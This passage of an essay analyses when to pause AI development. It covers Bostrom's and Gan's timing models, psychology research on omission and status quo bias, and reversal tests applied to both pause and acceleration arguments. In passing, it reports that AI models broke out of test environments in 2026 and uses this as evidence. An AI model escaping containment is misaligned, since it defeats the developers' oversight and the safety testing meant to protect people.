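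A single threshold also hides large differences between people. If a person considers only their own survival, *m*₀ is their death rate. Barnett cited figures showing that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, or about 0.2% a year. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, he should want to wait if the delay lowers the risk by more than 0.1 points a year. A woman of 85 with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the delay lowers the risk by nearly 8 points a year.

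Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier than his other calculations imply. People also care about others, so a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

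### When in development to pause

The comparison so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady pace, but Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general human-level work, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress and then very little. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his cases, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once such a system exists, before full deployment, and sometimes also to hurry beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

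Bostrom also considers tests that detect a dangerous system some of the time. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails. He warns that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that an early pause is usually better. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Following the AI Futures Project's judgments, he sets the probability of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. He then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start cuts this to 40%. If the company also moves its computing power from capability research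 to safety research, the pause cuts the risk to 15%.

In Gan's model, a month of delay is most valuable at the start and does more harm than good after about month 16. Danger comes both from creating a stronger AI system and from having one of a given strength around, and a pause stops only the first kind. Pausing is therefore fairly safe when the existing system is weak, but when it is very strong, a pause means living with it for another year. A late pause also comes after developers have taken some of the dangerous steps that new safety knowledge might have made less risky.

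In Bostrom's model, by contrast, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. He allows for death rates to rise around that time, for example because other AI systems help people make weapons, and agrees that this would shorten the best pause. Gan's assumption seems closer to what companies have reported, since their models had broken out of test environments by the summer of 2026. If a system can escape during testing, slowing down at that stage is dangerous.

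Stronger models may still make safety research more productive, which is Bostrom's main reason for waiting to pause. When Gan lets this productivity triple over the 18 months, the best time to pause is still the start. The best time moves to about month 9 only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes obsolete as models improve. Even then, the risk is only three percentage points higher with the early pause than with the later one (30% versus 27%).

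Gan's calculations also show how much depends on the productivity of safety research. If the initial risk is 5% rather than 75% and everything else in the model stays in proportion, the 12-month pause lowers the risk to about 1.9%, which is enough to justify the delay even with Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. But if safety research is only a tenth as productive, the pause lowers the risk only to about 4.6%, and the delay isn't worthwhile for people now alive even with the real death rate. As Gan points out, nobody has measured this productivity, so these models show that it matters but can't be used to determine its value.

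### Badly made pauses

All of these calculations assume that somebody can choose the date, but nobody can. Bostrom says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, and many of his warnings about ill-designed pauses concern politics. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If campaigners demand a pause but are ignored, and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing them. Badly written rules could also burden companies with paperwork and slow down useful products without reducing the real danger.

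He also worries that a short moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always wants to wait another minute. A group could have this problem even if each member is consistent, because the people who control the launch may always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry.

A LessWrong commenter argued that the model itself has this flaw, because it always considers only the people then alive, so if it recommends a three-year wait today, it will recommend the same wait next year. That is mostly wrong, since the risk falls during the wait and the recommended delay shrinks with it. But a weaker version of the problem remains. In the eight-year example above, children born during the wait would keep the average death rate near 0.76%, and a population that recalculated each year would launch after about 11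 years. The older people would have waited three years longer than was best for them.

Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of lasting too long. A tightly enforced international ban would stop development everywhere, which is an advantage while superintelligence is too dangerous to build and a serious drawback afterward. He is more optimistic about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the data centers are idle.

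### Objections to counting only people now alive

Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes future generations to a later paper, even though a premature launch could mean there is no "later". He also thinks that leaving them out allows Bostrom to disown the conclusions if anyone objects to them. In reply to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

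The method is reasonable, but the omitted part changes the answer a lot. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would replace the yearly death rate of individuals in the waiting rule with the yearly probability that something other than AI ends humanity. If that probability is 0.1% and the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. The threshold in Bostrom's model is 24 times higher.

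Even modest concern for later generations can lengthen the wait before launch. The LessWrong commenter who worried about an endlessly repeated wait also proposed a test in which people are willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, they would launch after about 22 years instead of 9, at a risk of 16% instead of 32%.

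There is disagreement about how much people care about the survival of humanity. Barnett asked readers to imagine that everyone now alive could have 100 years in a utopia, after which they would die painlessly and sentient aliens would take over the Earth. The alternative was that everyone would suffer for two years, die painfully and be replaced by new humans. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia, and he is probably right. But this only shows that there is a limit to what people would sacrifice to preserve the species, not that they would accept a 32% risk of extinction. Barnett also says that the scenario does not apply directly to AI.

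Häggström expects the average person to find such a gamble absurd. He also argues that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. Bostrom could answer that some of his models include caution about such gambles. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. In the simple choice between building now and never building, the degree of caution he takes from health economics lowers the threshold from 97% to 93%.

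That is a much smaller adjustment than Häggström's imagined reaction would require. To refuse a 5% risk of death in exchange for 1,400 years of life, someone would have to consider 1,400 years at most about 5% better than 40. Some people may think so. Bostrom discusses the idea that a life is full at around 70 and extra years add little, which he suspects comes from imagining those years with the illnesses of old age. In one study of hospitalized patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

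Others who refuse the gamble may value long life highly but care even more about their children or the continuation of the world they know. They might accept the same 5% risk from an actual operation, in which only they could die. If so, the surgery analogy fails for them, and persuading them that long lives are good would not change their minds.

A third objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows the catastrophe probability to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. The commenter who proposed the 10% test pointed out that almost everyone would find the second outcome monstrous. Yet it is arguably the better of the two, because the survivors could have descendants and humanity would continue. The commenter argued that anyone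 who places even slight value on humanity continuing should find the 97% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Jones acknowledges that his own model also treats 10% of people dying as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and says that many people's instinct to treat these differently could justify accepting less risk.

Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that the simple model is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be different from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the two had equally good outcomes by every measure. That may well be right, but it relies on a distinction between commission and omission, which his models leave out. The distinction also excuses only some of the people involved. A legislator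 who votes against a pause allows progress to continue, while a company that launches superintelligence after calculating that it has a 32% chance of killing everyone has done something more like holding the lottery.

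## What experiments show about omission bias and status quo bias

Psychologists have used scenarios about vaccines, runaway trains and salad dressing to test smaller versions of Bostrom's distinction between killing people by lottery and allowing progress to continue, which no experiment can test directly. Economists have run similar tests of people's preference for existing arrangements. In most of these experiments, the researchers kept the outcomes the same and varied how they came about or which option was already in place.

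### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children, and subjects named the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept 9 in 10,000. Most subjects named a figure well below that, according to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994). Those subjects accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

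Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when the researchers said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. It rose when they said that the vaccine was dangerous to a particular risk group, even though the overall death rate was the same and parents had no way to find out whether their child belonged to the group (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein 2012, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, a reprint of the study).

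Baron and Ritov's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If people compare vaccinating with doing nothing, deaths from the vaccine look like a loss and the flu deaths it prevents look like a gain. Loss aversion can't explain the subjects who accepted no risk from the vaccine, unless they gave the prevented deaths no weight.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied how people judge someone who harms another person on purpose. In one story, a club tennis player is about to face a professional who is allergic to cayenne pepper. The club player either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing when his opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated the recommendation as more immoral than the silence, and only one rated an omission as worse. In a second story, a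 witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet. Here, 39 students (68%) rated the lie as worse.

Some students might have assumed that John was more determined to do harm if he spoke up. The researchers therefore told 36 other students that John was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it himself. Of the 33 who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still thought that recommending the dressing was worse, and nobody thought the reverse. That share is much smaller than before, but the researchers had also changed the question format and left out who won the match.

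The same students read about a mechanic who can switch a runaway train between a track with two workers and a track with three. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to switch the train toward three workers than to leave it heading for three. When the train ended up heading for two, 10 preferred the mechanic who had switched it and 9 preferred the one who had done nothing. Many students blamed the mechanic more for a harmful act than for a harmful omission, but they did not agree on giving him extra credit for a helpful act.

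Spranca and colleagues call these patterns a bias because they assume that an act and an omission are morally equivalent if the intentions, knowledge and outcomes are the same. Most of the students who treated them differently in the tennis story reasoned that John did more to cause the illness by recommending the dressing. Some philosophers would accept this reason, so the results show that the distinction is common, but not that it is mistaken.

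Omission bias is harder to defend in choices that affect only the person choosing. In another experiment, 48 students imagined an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. They rated treatment and doing nothing on a scale from −100 to 100, both with these risks and with the risks reversed. When they imagined being the patient, they rated doing nothing 14 points higher than treatment on average across the two versions. But they rated treatment more than 80 points higher when it was safer, and doing nothing more than 110 points higher when that was safer. For most students, a five-percentage-point difference in risk easily outweighed any reluctance to act.

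### The preference for what already exists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, mostly in business, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some read that they had inherited money and had to choose among several investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments and that switching would cost almost nothing. With four investments to choose from, 47% chose municipal bonds if the money was already in them, 32% if it was not yet invested, and 21% if it was in something else. The result was clearest for bonds, but only 19 students were in the group that inherited them.

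The economists then pooled the results of six such questions. If a share *N* of students choose an option when nothing is in place yet, then approximately

share choosing it when it is the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83 × *N*

share choosing it when something else is the existing option = 0.83 × *N*

When two options are equally popular under a neutral description, about 59% of people choose the one presented as the status quo and 41% choose the other. Status quo framing raises an option's share by 0.17 × (1 − *N*), where *N* is its share under a neutral description. The increase is therefore largest for unpopular options and nearly disappears for an option that almost everyone would choose without the framing.

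These are differences between groups. If 59 people in 100 choose the existing option and 50 would have chosen it under a neutral description, the status quo swayed about nine of them, but nobody can tell which nine. The students also had nothing at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar attachment in Harvard employees' real choices of health plan and in the retirement savings of faculty across the United States, though these people also had more time to grow used to their choices.

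### Separating inaction from the status quo

An heir who leaves an inheritance where it is both keeps things as they are and does nothing, so the 1988 results don't show which of these attracted people. In 1992 Ritov and Baron separated the two by writing cases in which change would come unless someone acted. They also wrote cases in which both options required action and cases in which both led to something new. The table gives the results as Baron and Ritov summarize them, but uses the earlier example of the town and its marsh and river in place of the original cases.

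| How the choice works | Illustration | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction keeps the existing state | The marsh stays unless the town drains it. | Inaction, which keeps the existing state |
| Inaction changes the existing state | The river floods the valley unless the town builds a dam. | Inaction, which gives up the existing state |
| Both options require action | The marsh will dry out, and the town must pay either to restore it or to build on it. | Neither |
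| Both options lead to something new | The marsh will become a lake unless the town drains it. | Inaction |

People preferred to do nothing whenever they could, even if it meant losing what they had. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from acting, whether the act had kept the existing state or changed it. In a task that did not involve acting, where people only had to say what would make two options equally good, they showed no status quo bias.

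Ritov and Baron's results suggested that status quo bias was mostly omission bias, but later experiments found both. Schweitzer (1994) found an omission bias when neither option was the status quo, as Ritov and Baron had. He also found a status quo bias when neither option was an omission, which they had not. Baron and Ritov (1994) also found a status quo bias that was independent of omission bias. Omission bias is therefore the more robust finding, while a separate status quo bias appears in some experiments and not in others.

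One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions is closer to choosing a speed for AI development. Each student acted as a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought, and had to name a figure, so doing nothing was not an option. The previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. The students' average allocations were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000, so they differed about a quarter as much as the previous figures did. Some of this influence may be sensible, since a predecessor's figure is some evidence, though weak, of what works.

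Baron and Ritov also tested what people compare an act with. They asked 62 students at Ben-Gurion University about two investors who end the year with the same result, one by keeping his shares and one by switching to another company's. When both would have done better with the other choice, 42 students (68%) thought the investor who had kept his shares would feel better. The number was the same whether both investors had made money or both had lost it. When both would have done worse with the other choice, 24 (39%) thought so. People seem to compare an act mainly with what would have happened without it, and much less with how things stood beforehand.

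### The replications

Gilad Feldman, a psychologist at the University of Hong Kong, has led replications of the classic studies with larger groups and analysis plans published before the data came in. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) asked two groups of 311 and 316 Americans four of the 1988 questions. They calculate that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

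Status quo bias appeared in three of the four questions. Cohen's *h* measures the gap between two percentages, and a rise from 50% to 70% gives an *h* of about 0.41. When people split a road-safety budget, each split was more popular as the existing one than as an alternative, with an *h* of at least 0.44 in both groups. For investments, *h* ranged from 0.16 to 0.47, and for college jobs from 0.27 to 0.75. There was little or no effect for the color of a new car.

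Xiao and colleagues point out that changing a car's color costs nothing and the buyer knows what will arrive, whereas moving to another college has costs and uncertainties that the question doesn't mention. If that explains the difference, some of the apparent bias in the other questions was prudence. It would not explain why the 1988 students also favored the existing color.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans. Each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. Readers of the act rated the behavior more immoral than readers of the omission did, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of the act would judge it more harshly than a random reader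 of the omission about 62% of the time. Readers of the act also awarded the victim more money, by 0.53 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.40 in the witness story.

They also thought that the person who acted intended the harm more, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations. That belief would partly justify a harsher judgment, so the difference in judgments probably overstates the bias. The original design was better on this point, because students who compared the endings side by side could see that the intention was the same.

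The group's meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combines 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect is again 0.45 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 (very small) to 0.77 (large). Some tests suggested publication bias toward positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. The evidence therefore applies more directly to people who blame AI companies for being reckless than to legislators deciding how to vote on a pause.

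### The criticism of the vaccination studies

The vaccination results had seemed to apply outside the laboratory. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) reports on 200 surveys mailed to subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against vaccinating children for whooping cough. Mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But the magazine's readers are unlikely to be typical parents, and a mother who has already refused a vaccine may answer a hypothetical question in a way that fits her decision.

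Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the evidence for a general omission bias was weak. Jamison and colleagues summarize several objections. One is that asking people for the highest risk they would accept makes them weigh unfamiliar probabilities, when a researcher could simply ask whether they would vaccinate. Another is that some parents may hold fixed beliefs about life and death and never consider an option that could kill a child. The critics also doubted that the effect would appear if each person saw only one version of a case.

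Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. They also took up Prentice and Koehler's suggestion that some apparent omission bias is a preference for whatever is normal. In a country that vaccinates everyone, for example, refusing is unusual, and people might blame a parent more for it. Baron and Ritov thought the bias would probably not vanish when people noticed the comparison, and they and their colleagues continued to defend presenting cases side by side as the way to hold intention constant.

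The 2020 replication found the effect without probabilities or side-by-side cases, which addresses part of the criticism. But it tested judgments of a cheat and a dishonest witness and did not repeat the vaccination choice. The meta-analysis also found weaker effects for decisions, so Connolly and Reb's doubts about vaccination are still reasonable.

### From vaccines to AI

The subjects in the vaccine experiment knew that the flu killed 10 children in 10,000, so they could see when refusing the vaccine was more dangerous. Nobody has such figures for AI, so it is harder to call a preference for inaction on AI a bias. The risk-group result suggests that missing information makes people more reluctant to act. But in that case the flu's danger was known and only the vaccine's was uncertain, whereas both building frontier AI and pausing it have uncertain consequences.

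In the vaccine experiment, both the vaccine and the flu could kill a child, so the researchers could attribute people's reluctance to vaccinate to how the death came about. The feared outcomes of building AI and of pausing it are different, because people can end a pause but cannot undo an extinction. Someone who prefers to risk the delay may be biased toward inaction or toward the status quo, or may think extinction is worse than the deaths from waiting.

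Few of these experiments involve decisions on behalf of many people. In the brain-damage experiment, the students also took the roles of a physician with one patient and a public health official with many. They favored inaction by 11 points as the physician and 23 as the official, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the role mattered. The official's choice was also final, and she did not have to persuade voters or consider whether another country would go ahead if she refused. Governments deciding about AI have to consider both.

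The researchers also decided what counted as acting. John either speaks or stays silent, and the mechanic either moves the switch or leaves it alone. A government has to act to impose a pause on AI, while a company pauses by stopping work, so the same preference for inaction could lead a legislator to vote against a pause and an engineer to support it.

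## Whether either side's reasoning is biased

Opponents of a pause sometimes attribute fear of AI to status quo bias. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed that bias and a dislike of uncertainty, and a reader replied that optimists are just as likely to be biased. The reader had a point, because it is easy to accuse almost anyone of bias. To support the accusation, the accuser has to show that a person's preference changes when only the description or the default changes, and that no good reason explains the change.

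People can favor the default without being biased if they have a good reason to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them trade. About 90% kept what they had, although by chance about half should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord do not treat this as clear evidence of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would give them a reason to keep them.

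Since nobody can randomly assign people a pace of AI progress, one way to test for bias is to imagine versions of the choice between pausing and accelerating AI that differ in one respect and see whether one's answer changes. Most people in this dispute have never answered such questions in public, so the tests apply to arguments rather than to the people making them.

### Reversing the direction

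The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for arguments about raising human intelligence. Many people think that a safe way to make everyone smarter would do more harm than good, and nearly all of them would also oppose making everyone less intelligent. They must therefore think that a small change in either direction would make things worse. When something can take a wide range of values, this is true of few of them, so it would be a coincidence if it were true of the present one. Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who rejects both changes to explain the coincidence, and they suspect status quo bias if the person cannot. Some people can explain it. For example, the expense of switching is a respectable reason for the United States to keep its old units of measurement, although the metric system is better.

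A pause would hold AI at its present capability, so pause advocates can be asked whether AI should have advanced more slowly and be less capable today. The signers of the 2023 letter wanted to stop at GPT-4, and many people who want a pause now would stop at today's far stronger models. Someone who was content with the newest AI both times, and opposed only the next step, seems to be basing their position on whatever AI is newest rather than on a view about how capable AI should be.

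Some pause advocates avoid this problem. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs much smaller than those that produced today's frontier models, so its supporters cannot think the present level is ideal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have a general fear of novelty. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition to superintelligence, so they would presumably also pass Bostrom and Ord's original test.

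Other advocates of a pause are glad of past progress but want it to stop here. That is defensible if danger rises steeply beyond some level and there are signs that the level is close. Wanting to stop at the current level then needn't reflect an attachment to it. On this view, advocates moved the line because the evidence changed, and the models that broke out of test environments in 2026 are better evidence than anyone had in 2023. Still, advocates who have seen several warning signs without the danger following should trust new ones a little less. How much less depends on what they expected. A signer who gave GPT-4's successors a 2% chance of causing a disaster learned little when they caused none.

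The matching question for an accelerationist is whether AI should advance even faster than it does. Barnett and Andreessen want more speed, so they don't have to explain why the current pace happens to be the right one. People who oppose both slowing AI down and speeding it up do. For example, the length of tasks that models can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Suppose someone thought seven months was about right then, thinks four is about right now, and would oppose both a law restoring the old pace and a subsidy shortening the doubling time to three months. That person is letting their preferred pace follow the trend as uncritically as some pause advocates let their preferred stopping point follow the frontier.

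Sacks could answer that he is defending companies' right to choose their pace, not any particular pace. That is a reason for his position, but it doesn't show that companies choose well. A company that speeds up would bear only a tiny share of the losses if its model caused a catastrophe, which encourages it to go too fast. It would also collect only part of the value if its model cured cancer, which encourages it to go too slowly. The two errors would cancel out only by another coincidence.

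Bostrom and Ord warn that the reversal test is weaker evidence of bias when the changes are large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best. Rejecting both a 10% slowdown and a 10% speedup is therefore more suspicious than rejecting both a complete halt and a doubling of speed. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose and that they overlook one way of answering it. The expense of switching is also harder to dismiss for AI, because Bostrom and Ord set one-off costs against permanent benefits, whereas governments would have to pay for monitoring in every year of a pause.

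Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test, a stronger version of their reversal test, avoids the problem of transition costs by imagining an accident. A chemical pollutes the water and damages people's brains, so everyone takes a gene therapy that makes up the loss. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which would leave people smarter than they were before the accident. Nobody would poison the water to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

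The same story works for AI. Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the pace of progress, and governments restore the old pace with research subsidies. Five years later the factories recover, and AI would advance at twice the old pace if the subsidies stayed. Someone who approved of the subsidies and would now keep them has a reason to want subsidies today, even without an earthquake. Suppose instead that a lucky discovery doubles the pace, and governments bring it back down with licensing rules. Five years later the discovery stops speeding up progress, and AI would advance at half the old pace if the rules stayed. Someone who approved of the rules and would now keep them has a reason to want them today. Someone who would cancel the subsidies in the first case and the rules in the second is defending the present pace, and has to explain why it is better than a faster or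 slower one.

### A year sooner or a year later

In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter who favored a slowdown said he would accept roughly 0.1 percentage points of existential risk to avoid a year of delay. Another replied that he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1% risk of extinction to get human-level AI a year sooner, and guessed that society's limit was nearer 0.01%. The first commenter pointed out that governments seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce. He suspected status quo bias, and wrote that speeding AI up by a year if that added 0.1 points of risk might be very different from slowing it down by a year to remove 0.1 points.

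If people were consistent, the largest extra risk they would accept to have advanced AI a year sooner would determine both whether they support a pause and whether they support acceleration.

| Largest extra risk accepted for a year's earlier arrival | Speed up by a year, adding 0.1 points of risk? | Slow down by a year, removing 0.1 points of risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | No | Yes |
| 1 point | Yes | No |

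No single number produces "no" in both columns, so a government that rejected both a slowdown and a speedup would be treating its current schedule as special. It might have good reasons to do so, since a slowdown needs enforcement, a speedup needs money, and the next year of safety research may achieve less than the last one did. The commenter noted that governments do not yet take human-level AI seriously, and a government that doesn't believe the estimates is not biased in this sense.

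A 0.1% chance of killing everyone means 8.2 million expected deaths. For someone who only counts the deaths of people now alive, accepting that risk to speed up AI by a year is worthwhile if AI would go on to prevent more than about 13% of the 62 million deaths that occur each year. A third participant thought ordinary people's limit was closer to 1 percentage point of risk, because societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. The commenter who favored a slowdown replied that by this standard people hardly care about aging either, since they invest even less in stopping it. Existing budgets are also weak evidence because, if governments are biased toward what they already do, their spending will reflect that bias as well as their values.

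### Swapping who acts

Suppose AI advanced by itself, with no engineers involved, and flipping a switch would stop it at no expense and without forcing anyone to do anything.

If AI were going to arrive without anyone building it, a pause advocate could no longer complain that developers were reckless or acting without consent. An advocate who believes the risk is 10% would almost certainly still flip a switch to stop it, much as people would try to deflect an asteroid, although deflecting an asteroid would not mean giving up any cures.

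The answer may change at lower risks. Someone might want to stop companies from imposing a 1% risk but not flip a switch to stop an AI that grows on its own and carries the same risk. If she believes in rights, she can explain the difference by saying that people have a claim against companies that endanger them but not against natural processes. This explanation is convincing if she treats other dangers the same way, for example by accepting more natural radon in her cellar than radioactive gas from a factory. If she draws the distinction only for AI, it is probably an excuse.

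The switch also removes many of opponents' objections to a pause. No official has to inspect a data center, no rival country can cheat, and no startup has to follow rules that suit its larger competitors. An opponent who would flip the switch objects only to governments stopping AI, and should become more open to a pause as verification gets cheaper. Barnett would presumably leave the switch alone at the level of risk he believes in, and his reasons, the benefits and the low risk, do not depend on who acts.

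The default can also be reversed. Suppose AI development stopped every January unless Congress voted to restart it. A legislator who now opposes pause bills might hesitate to vote for a restart if she believed the estimates of people like Hubinger. If she would vote against both a restart and a pause, her choice depends on the default. Voting down a pause has the same outcome as voting for a restart, but nobody seems to have caused the deaths that might follow a failed pause bill. Difficulty of enforcement does not explain the difference if a halt would be equally hard to maintain in both cases.

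Altman's remark that technology happens because it is possible makes AI development sound like the forest, which grows on its own. Even if the remark were true, it would be a poor argument for letting AI development continue unchecked, because people also protect themselves from natural processes. Those who live beside a growing forest cut firebreaks, and towns guard against floods.

Barnett finds the distinction between causing and allowing harm unconvincing when critics use it against AI companies. But he draws a version of it himself when he sharply separates a government that blocks medical progress by force from a person who merely declines to contribute to it. If the distinction counts against officials who block a cure, it also counts against companies that release a deadly model. He could reply that he uses it only to assign blame and judges policies by their outcomes, but then it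 should not affect his choice between policies.

### Equalizing the outcomes

Building and pausing lead to different outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the outcomes or to how they come about. An invented case can make the outcomes equally bad. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance that a criminal will use it to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Withholding the model carries a 1% chance that a natural pandemic it would have prevented kills 100 million people. The expected toll is one million deaths either way.

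Andreessen calls deaths that result from blocking an AI a form of murder, which would cover officials who withhold this model. Suppose that legislators also could have saved 100 million people, but voted down the safeguard that would have stopped the criminal. If Andreessen says that the legislators only failed to act, he is distinguishing acts from omissions, and the company that released the model also acted. He can call all of them murderers or none of them, but he cannot reserve the word for people who slow AI down.

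Pause advocates have a similar difficulty with the 170,000 people who die every day. Suppose a new disease appeared this year and killed that many people a day, of the same ages as the people who die now, and that only advanced AI could cure it. Governments closed schools and borders over COVID, which killed far fewer people a day. Someone who would speed up AI to end the new disease, but who accepts today's deaths as part of life, treats familiar deaths as less serious than unfamiliar ones. Age cannot explain the difference. A LessWrong commenter guessed that most people care five to ten times as much about preventing the deaths of children and younger adults as about letting people live to 130, but that weighting would apply equally to both sets of deaths because the ages are the same.

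Anyone who sees no value in the longer lives that AI might bring should be able to say whether lives ten years shorter would be an improvement. It is not enough to reply that everyone has to die sometime. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, worried that much longer lives might be worth less. It also said that it would not want to undo the past century's gains in life expectancy, which came to thirty years in the United States, and that it did not think the current average lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject.

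A pause advocate can pass this test by giving the same answer whether the disease is new or old. In either case, a 10% chance of killing everyone may be too great a risk to take to end a disease that kills under 1% of people a year.

### Reasons for caution

Uncertainty about the outcome is a common but weak reason for waiting. Bostrom and Ord point out that results could be unexpectedly good as well as bad, so uncertainty favors leaving things alone only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, unable to foresee music or literature. The example fits AI less well than human enhancement, because the tribe would have gained the new abilities itself, whereas a superintelligence would have them instead of us and might not share the benefits.

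Irreversibility is a better reason to wait, because a society that waits can still launch superintelligence later, whereas extinction is permanent. Waiting is worthwhile if people expect to learn something in the meantime, as in the case from Gans's model where researchers discover the harm during the pause. If they expect to learn nothing, waiting only postpones the same gamble, and the people who die in the meantime will not have the option to launch later. So the argument supports a pause with a large research program much better than a halt alone.

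Waiting has dangers of its own, which people overlook if they treat the present as safe. The LessWrong commenter who favored a slowdown put the chance of an outside shock, such as a war or a pandemic, that would leave AI development under worse control at about 1% a year. If, pessimistically, every such shock ended in catastrophe, and AI itself carried a 20% risk, a delay would have to lower the AI risk by at least 0.8 percentage points a year to be worthwhile, even for someone who cared only about humanity's survival. Advocates who expect a pause to lower the risk by much more than that can account for these dangers and still favor a pause.

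People may also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. One critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* listed happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Commenters disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One cited rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on their current citizens, and often leave debts to later generations. Both observations fit a real but limited concern for the future.

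The wish for an understandable world is harder to assess, because it is a preference for something like the existing state. Bostrom and Ord count people's emotional reactions to a change among its consequences, so on their view distress at a strange new world is a reason against creating one. They add that people tend to overestimate how long such reactions last. A pause advocate can use this reason but should probably discount it, and it is far too small to settle a choice with billions of lives at stake.

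### Reasons for speed

The simplest argument for speed is that the risk is low. Someone who believes that AI will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe, and will cure many diseases, can give the same answer however the choice is described. But the three tests hold a person's estimates fixed, so they cannot detect bias in the estimates. An investor may underrate the danger because he wants to profit, and a campaigner may overrate it after years among people who share her fears.

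Barnett also accuses the other side of inconsistency. He says that people ask him why he ignores the next billions of years in debates about AI, but that this question almost never comes up elsewhere. That is a fair complaint about anyone who considers future generations only when the topic is AI. It has less force against Bostrom's 2003 argument, which covers every risk of extinction. Few ordinary decisions affect whether future generations will exist, so it isn't surprising that the question seldom arises outside this debate.

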